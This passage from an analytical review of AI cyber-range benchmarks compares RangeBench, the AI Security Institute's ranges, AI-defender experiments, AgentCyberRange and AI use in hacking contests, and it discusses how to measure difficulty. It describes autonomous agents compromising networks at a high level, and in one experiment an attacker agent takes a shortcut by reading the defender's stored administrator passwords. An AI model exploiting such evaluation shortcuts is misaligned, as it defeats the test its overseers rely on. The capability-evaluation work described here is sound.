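Among attempts that compromised the first machine, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed to complete the chain. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". The gap doesn't show that exploiting a vulnerability is harder when it is part of a chain, because every model did better on the later machines it reached than on the first. Kimi-K3, for instance, succeeded on about 87% of the second machines it reached and 87% of the third. If every machine had been as hard as the first and the outcomes independent, Kimi-K3 would have completed only 40% of the chains.

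Part of the reason is that an agent that refuses the task or gives up early never reaches the later machines. The researchers acknowledge that they did not start any runs with access to the first machine, which they would have needed to do to separate the difficulty of the later exploits from the difficulty of managing a long attack.

The information given to agents mattered more than the number of hops. At the lowest level, agents knew only the first machine's address and the objective. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest added the services on each target, their CVEs and any credentials the attack required.

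| Model | Address and objective | With a network map | With services, CVEs and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The highest level removes much of the difficulty of a multi-step attack, because the agent doesn't have to identify the vulnerabilities or find the credentials. It may also let a model recall what it has read about a named CVE.

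Withholding information seems to matter most after the first compromise. In a collection of recorded runs, Kimi-K3 compromised at least one machine in 74% of runs with the most information and 46% with the least. Among the runs that got that far, 76% completed the chain with the most information and 33% with the least. An agent given the least information starts with the address of the first machine but has to find the other two.

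Success rates were about ten percentage points lower on the largest networks than on the smallest, falling from 60.8% to 50.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 29.0% to 19.2% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Agents also made 51–74% more tool calls, as they spent more effort on machines unrelated to the attack.

The time limit may explain some of this drop. In the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including delays that didn't count toward the agent's one-hour limit. Many runs must therefore have ended at or near the limit. The limit doesn't explain GPT-5.6-Luna's low scores, because that model usually stopped well before its time ran out.

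With only one attempt per condition, the results can't show how much a model's performance on a given range varies by chance. Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains, rather than the 1,148 ranges, as independent observations, which gives a deliberately cautious margin of error of 8 percentage points for each model's overall score and 16 for the difference between two models. Kimi-K3's 32-point lead over GPT-5.6-Luna is well outside the 16-point margin, but its 14.5-point lead over GLM-5.2 is within it.

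The four models were also weaker than the best models of their time. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes tests in which GLM-5.2 was well behind GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 on the AI Security Institute's 32-step network.

### How realistic the ranges are

RangeBench's vulnerabilities come from real products and date from 2010 to 2026. Its networks are divided into layers with restricted traffic between them, and they include machines that are irrelevant to the attack. An agent therefore has to do some of the searching and moving through a network that a single rebuilt CVE doesn't require.

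Every attack goes through three vulnerable machines in a line. Real intruders can often choose among several routes or combine what they find in different places. RangeFactory's data format allows branching attacks, but the researchers did not test any. The ranges run entirely in Linux containers, so they leave out Windows account systems and cloud permissions, which matter in many company networks. Every vulnerability is publicly known, and no one is defending the network.

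Experts' ranges have often had similar limits. The AI Security Institute describes its own as sequential chains of attack without active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. A newer expert-built range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke through in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

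In its present form, RangeFactory could not produce a network like Zero Energy, because it builds every range around a route it has chosen in advance. It would need to search a finished network for attacks, as AEGIS does.

### Adding AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, describes experiments in which AI agents defended a network while another agent attacked it. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, which employs many of the researchers.

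The researchers first used two networks from MHBench, an open-source platform. Without a defender, the attacker captured all six flags in a six-machine network and 20 of 30 in a larger one. With a single defender protecting one important machine, the attacker still captured four of the six flags and 18 to 21 of the 30. When every machine had its own defender, or one defender controlled them all, the attacker captured nothing in the hour allowed.

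In the 30-machine network, however, the defenders achieved this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company could not protect itself this way. A fairer test would require services to stay up, as attack-and-defence contests do.

The researchers then used two professional training networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare and received the administrators' passwords and a full description of the network.

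| Network | Defender | Machines compromised | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare and government | None | All 15, plus one found during the attack | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
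| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

In their summary, the researchers say defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the company network, where the number of compromised machines fell from 11 to 6. The range leaves out the defenders that guarded one machine and alias2-mini's failure on the company network, where it locked itself out after about four hours.

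Claude's partial success there also ended badly. Claude changed the administrators' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands Claude used to make the changes. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read a new password in those commands and took control of the server that manages the network's accounts.

The defended runs on the healthcare and government network were much shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had needed without opposition. The shorter time doesn't fully explain the zeros, because the attacker had compromised three machines in its first undefended session of just over four hours. But alias2-mini contributed little to its result, since it put firewall rules on its own machine and did not monitor the part of the network under attack. The researchers attribute the outcome mainly to security measures already in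 place, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with more runs, suggests that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of defender. Across 20 attacks on the same two networks, the attacker imitated five known hacking groups. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded. All ten on the other network failed or ended in stalemate, though in one of them the attacker compromised two machines after the defender's session had ended.

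The defender still affected how much damage the attacker did. On the company network, the attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines when Claude defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided who won. But the experiments used only two networks, which also differed in their passwords and other protections, so they can't isolate the effect of layout.

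These experiments also tested different skills than RangeBench does. On the company network without a defender, the attacker moved from machine to machine using default or reused passwords and the administrators' own tools, without exploiting any software vulnerabilities. RangeFactory can pass credentials along a chain, but it builds every hop around a CVE.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defended networks will remain challenging because attackers and defenders will improve together. But an attacker's score then also depends on the defender, so a lower score could mean a weaker attacker or a better defender. Using the same defender for every model would make scores comparable, but a strong enough attacker would beat it every time.

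Defenders also weaken the proof that a range is solvable. RangeFactory's stored attack shows that its route works on an undefended network, but a defender may close that route before the attacker reaches it. Defenders can also create shortcuts. In one early experiment, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a computer they shared and used the administrators' passwords listed there. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

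Security controls that don't change during a test avoid some of these problems. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested whether agents could keep their access to a machine after events such as restarts. Success rates were 27.6–44.8% on the main tasks but 5.5–13.3% on tasks with built-in security controls.

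## 2026: how generated and human-built challenges compare in difficulty

An agent's success rate on RangeBench does not measure how hard the task would be for a skilled person. That difficulty is known for challenges from human contests, because people have already attempted them.

### How contests measure difficulty

Suppose a contest includes the parcel company's website as a challenge. The organisers give it 200 points, and 60 of the 300 teams solve it, the first after 25 minutes. Points, number of solves and time to first solve are all measures of difficulty, but each can be misleading.

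Points set before a contest reflect the organisers' opinion of how hard each challenge is. If the organisers instead lower a challenge's value as more teams solve it, the final points mostly reflect the share of teams that solved it. That share depends on who entered, since most professional teams might solve a website challenge that 80% of student teams fail. Teams that never opened the challenge also count as having failed it.

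First-solve time depends only on the fastest team, so the number of beginners taking part doesn't affect it. It also suits a set like Cybench, which combines challenges from four competitions, because minutes are a common unit across competitions and points may not be.

The number of strong teams still matters. If every team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the solution in any minute, the first solve will come after about 100 minutes on average with ten teams, and after about 10 minutes with 100 teams. The same challenge therefore looks ten times easier in the larger contest. The clock also usually starts when the organisers release the challenge, when the best team may still be busy with another one.

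Despite these faults, first-solve time was a useful guide to what models could do in 2024. Without hints, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested that year solved a challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

### Cybench runs out

Cybench no longer separates the best models. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's system card (its testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% on 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges. Anthropic left out the other five because of technical constraints. Some of those may be hard, but five challenges are too few to rank models that solve all the rest.

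Cybench is still used for other purposes. *Beyond Success Rate*, which studies what agents cost to run, uses 39 of its challenges and averages three runs on each. However, developers have turned to other tests to measure ability. Anthropic did not include Cybench among the five cybersecurity evaluations in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The five included ExploitGym, which uses rebuilt real vulnerabilities and also appears in Anthropic's September summary of results for Claude Mythos 5.1.

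ExploitGym still has room for higher scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, scored 48.5% in November, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In the original study in May, all the models together had solved 239 of the 898 instances. If OpenAI used the full set and counted only the intended vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 436 instances, so at least 197 of those unsolved in May were hard but possible.

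A score can also depend on which version of a model the evaluator uses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A low score for Fable could therefore mean that it refused the task.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

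The AI Security Institute's separate challenges are also close to saturated. In November 2025, the institute estimated that models' cybersecurity abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Abilities would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

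The institute expresses these abilities as time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An evaluator can't put a generated challenge on this scale until people have attempted it or someone has estimated how long it would take them.

The institute's two older cyber ranges went unsolved a little longer. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation of a company network with weak defences. In May, a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the seven-step industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

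The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months on it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). They listed likely threats to the network and had its security design reviewed, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

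GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, Thesis9 reports. The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

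Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, and eleven in eleven with 76%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The Zero Energy results therefore clearly separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but they don't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra. The set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start makes its runs even harder to interpret. A measurement scale would also need many ranges rather than one.

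### AgentCyberRange

Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build *AgentCyberRange*, a much larger test. One part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of the vulnerabilities, 56 were already public and 18 were not. The experts planted the other 36 behind ordinary parts of the applications, so that an agent must explore before it can attack. The other part has eight company-style networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to the intended attacks and 113 are decoys.

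In the June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models. Given only a starting address, it averaged 16.1% on the web applications and 31.7% on the networks. With specific hints, it reached 33.0% and 46.3%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best models can now do.

The web results also suggest that vulnerabilities are harder to find when it takes more interactions to reach their pages from an application's front page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away but only 11% of those six away. A program that inserts flaws could control this source of difficulty by placing them at a chosen depth. LAVA's bugs, by contrast, mostly sat on or near the path that ordinary inputs take.

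On the networks, agents wasted effort on machines with no weakness and failed to use what they found. One attack required an agent to take over an internal wiki, recover a login from it, and find the password to a source code repository in the wiki. The agent then had to read the code of a third application and discover a new vulnerability in it. Agents got into the wiki but didn't search it systematically. RangeFactory's chains, which go from one public CVE to the next, don't require an agent to find a new vulnerability by reading code.

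### Contestants now use AI too

Contest results from 2026 no longer measure only how hard challenges are for people. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, a July 2026 study from the University of Warwick, reports that teams at DiceCTF, a prominent international contest, were the first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges and openly credited their AI agents. At other recent events, AI-assisted teams recorded first solves faster than any person working alone could have.

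Some organisers have underestimated how well language models can solve hacking challenges. Before one university contest for beginners, the organisers told the researchers that language models were not much help. The researchers later ran an agent on the contest, and it solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes.

At Insomni'hack, a Swiss contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. The organisers distributed one of the other three on physical media because it was about eight gigabytes. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required players to trick the organisers in person. An evaluator could hardly use these three to test an agent's skill at breaking into computers.

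The study relies on a few contests, the researchers' own experience as players and only three interviews. It shows that AI has affected some first-solve times, but not by how much.

*The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, an August 2026 brief from Hack The Box, which runs contests and sells security training, covers the company's 2026 contest for business teams. An account was set aside for an AI agent by 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. These agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but that figure excludes any AI help people got while using their own accounts.

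The brief also compares three years of the contest:

| Year | Median time of a solve, from the start of the event | Teams that solved everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

AI is one likely cause, but the challenges, teams and other tools also changed. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the data can't separate these causes. The times also run from the start of the event, so they include hours when a team was asleep or working on something else.

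In a November 2025 contest, human-only and AI-assisted teams faced the same 36 challenges, which allowed a more direct comparison. The solve rate of AI-assisted teams was 3.2 times that of human-only teams across all active teams, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. However, the best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster. Teams do not appear to have been assigned to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect who chose to use AI.

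A three- to fourfold speed-up, taken at face value, would cut a first-solve time of 60 minutes to between 15 and 20. An evaluator could try to correct for this, but the speed-up probably differs between cryptography and web challenges and will change with each new model.

Capable AI agents did not affect first-solve times for challenges from before about 2023, but players have had years to publish the solutions. New challenges avoid that problem, but their first-solve times partly reflect the AI systems contestants used. Evaluators could avoid both problems by paying experts to solve new challenges without AI, but this would take a lot of the experts' time.

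### What generated challenges offer instead

A newly generated challenge has no contest history to indicate its difficulty, but its maker can change one feature at a time and measure the effect. RangeBench, for instance, uses matched versions to measure separately how much agents' success falls in larger networks and how much it rises when they receive more information. Contest challenges rarely come in matched versions, so researchers cannot tell from a three-hour first-solve time whether a challenge was long, obscure or tedious.

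This approach expresses difficulty in terms of particular agents, so its results will be hard to interpret once those agents are obsolete. A 15% completion rate by Kimi-K3 will mean little by then, whereas three hours of an expert's time will still be easy to understand. Evaluators could reduce the problem by always including an older model with downloadable weights, which its developer can't withdraw. They could also ask experts to attempt a random sample of the generated challenges and use the results to estimate human times for the rest.

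### Comparing the two kinds directly

To compare the difficulty of generated and human-built challenges, evaluators would need to give both to the same agents or people under the same conditions. AutoCTF did this in 2017, but with only three teams and eight challenges.

RangeBench and AgentCyberRange allow a rough comparison because both tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and defined three similar levels of information. Given only a starting address, the model averaged 12.2% on the expert-built networks and completed 8.1% of the generated chains.

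These scores don't show that the generated networks are harder. Jiang and colleagues counted only complete three-machine attacks, while the expert-built test scores each machine separately. A machine-by-machine score on RangeBench would be higher than 8.1%, and might well exceed 12.2%. Agents also had two hours and 500 steps on the expert-built networks, compared with one hour and 300 turns on RangeBench, and the two tests used different software to connect the model to its tools.

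The highest level of hints multiplied success rates by 3.6 to 5.2 on RangeBench, but multiplied GPT-5.5's success rate by only about 1.5 on the expert-built networks. One possible reason is that much of RangeBench's difficulty lies in identifying known vulnerabilities, while the expert-built networks remain hard even when the agent knows which vulnerabilities are present. But GPT-5.5 also started from a much higher score on the expert-built networks than any model did on RangeBench, which left less room for a proportional increase.

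If each challenge counts as one pass or fail, evaluators would need roughly 390 generated and 390 human-built challenges for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between solve rates near 50%. About 40 of each would be enough to detect a 30-point difference. The two groups would also have to match in category and in the information given to agents, since a difference in either could explain the result.

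### Luck and partial progress

The same agent can do well on a challenge in one run and badly in the next. GPT-5.5 attempted all the web applications in *AgentCyberRange* three times and found 31 different vulnerabilities in total. It found 17 of them in at least two runs, and the published averages imply that it found only five in all three. In one network, it used a ready-made attack tool and failed to take over a machine, but in another run it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

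Such a model scores 16% on the web applications when averaged over three runs, and 28% when counting every vulnerability it found at least once. The average better describes what to expect from one attempt, while the higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Repeating runs reduces this kind of luck, but it doesn't make up for having too few challenges. If a model solves half of 39 challenges, its estimated success rate on similar challenges has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. More runs wouldn't reduce that margin if the model solved the same half every time. With 287 challenges, the margin falls to about six points. This added precision is one of the clearest advantages of generating challenges, although the gain is smaller when challenges share parts, as RangeBench's chains share vulnerabilities.

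Partial credit also provides more information from each attempt. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* tested ten models on ten vulnerable machines. In preliminary trials, no agent gained full control of any machine, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given every agent a zero. The researchers instead divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a service or recovering a password, and had language models check the logs for them. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The test excluded expensive models, so this result doesn't measure the best models available in 2026.

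The checkpoints came from published explanations of each challenge, so the method only worked on challenges whose solutions were already public. Researchers filtered known explanations out of the agents' web searches but could not remove them from the models' training data. A generated challenge avoids this problem because its reference solution can supply the checkpoints without being published. For example, RangeFactory places a hidden objective on each machine, which let Jiang and colleagues report how far each attack got.

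Checkpoints work best when there is only one route to the flag. An agent that finds a different route may skip several checkpoints and get less credit than it deserves. ExploitGym's agents often used unintended vulnerabilities, so this could happen regularly with rebuilt software. In a network like Zero Energy, which has no planted route, evaluators can't write a list of required steps in advance.

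### Can a model build a challenge it can't solve?

A generator has to show that each challenge has a solution. If it can do this only by solving the challenge, it can't validate challenges beyond its own ability. The best available model could then never build a test that it finds hard, and generated challenges would always be easiest for the models that evaluators most want to test.

A generator can start with the solution and work backwards, as Random-Crypto does when it chooses the flag first and then encrypts it. This can make a challenge very hard, since a program can multiply two large prime numbers instantly even if nobody can recover them from the result. But a fair challenge must also be solvable, so the generator has to leave a weakness, such as primes that are too small. Someone must already know how to exploit that weakness, and a solver who knows it too will find the challenge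 routine.

Working backwards is harder with software, because someone who knows where a flaw is may still not know how to reach it. CyberForge's models often couldn't trigger the flaws they had planted.

A generator can also make a challenge harder by withholding information it used to build it, and RangeBench provides good evidence for this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had guides to the exploits when it confirmed that the 1,148 ranges were solvable. Without the guides, and given only the first address and the objective, it failed on about 1,055 of them. Kimi-K3, which did not build the ranges, completed 55.7% when the targets were named and 15.4% when they were not.

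The objection therefore does not hold in general, but withholding information makes a challenge hard only until the solver can recover it. RangeBench's vulnerabilities are all public, so a model that recognises software versions well and remembers the relevant CVEs would gain much of the advantage that the guides gave the builder.

### Would longer chains stay hard?

A generator can also make a challenge harder by chaining together more steps that it can already complete individually. When the targets were named, Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 73.8% of attempts and about 87% of the later machines it reached. If the 87% rate stayed constant, its chance of completing a chain of n machines would be 0.738 × 0.87^(n − 1).

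The table compares this with an imaginary model that succeeds on 97% of all machines, including the first.

| Machines in the chain | Kimi-K3, if its rate stayed constant | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 97% |
| 3 | 56% | 91% |
| 5 | 42% | 86% |
| 10 | 21% | 74% |
| 20 | 5% | 54% |

Longer chains would delay saturation and make very reliable models easier to tell apart. Success rates of 97% and 99% per machine are hard to distinguish on one machine, but they become 54% and 82% over a chain of twenty. Better models could still catch up quickly, since the imaginary model in the table does as well on ten machines as Kimi-K3 does on one.

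These numbers are only an illustration. Jiang and colleagues tested no chains longer than three machines, so the constant rate rests on two measurements. The true rate could rise along a longer chain, because the attempts that get furthest tend to be on the easier chains. But Deng and colleagues found that agents in long attacks often forget or mismanage what they have learned, which would lower the rate. RangeBench's one-hour limit would also lower it, since Kimi-K3's median run on three machines already took about 45 minutes, and ten machines would take about two and a half hours at the same pace.

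Longer chains would also be harder to validate. The guided agent completed 62.4% of the candidate ranges with three machines. If every machine added the same risk of failure, the agent would complete about 21% of ranges with ten, and RangeFactory would discard the rest.

The AI Security Institute's ranges give another reason for caution, because the number of steps was clearly a poor guide to which range was harder. The Last Ones has 32 steps and Cooling Tower has seven, yet models completed The Last Ones first. If all the steps within a range were equally hard and independent, six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones would imply a success rate of 98.4% per step, compared with 84% for three in ten at Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few for precise estimates, and the designers decide what counts as a step.

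Long challenges may also test different abilities from the ones that experts' challenges test. Burket and colleagues argued that experts are challenged by the need to discover something unusual. Completing ten familiar exploits in a row requires reliability, memory and patience. An agent with all three could still miss a new idea that a human expert would see, and an agent that is good at finding new ideas could lose track of a password at the eighth machine. A single score for long chains would not separate these abilities, so evaluators who care about discovery need challenges that test it on its own.

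It is less clear than it was in 2015 that people can keep supplying such challenges. The three that AI failed to solve at Insomni'hack were hard because of file size, physical hardware and the need to talk to people, rather than an original vulnerability. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), the founder of a security company complains more generally that his agents beat every public cybersecurity test within four weeks.

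Zero Energy suggests a way around the objection that doesn't require anyone to know the solution. Its builders made a realistic, well-protected network without planting a route through it, and GPT-6 Astra showed that a route existed by finding one. A generator could build many such networks. The drawback is that until some agent succeeds, nobody can tell whether a network is too hard for the agents tried or impossible to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and its results alone could not show which was true.
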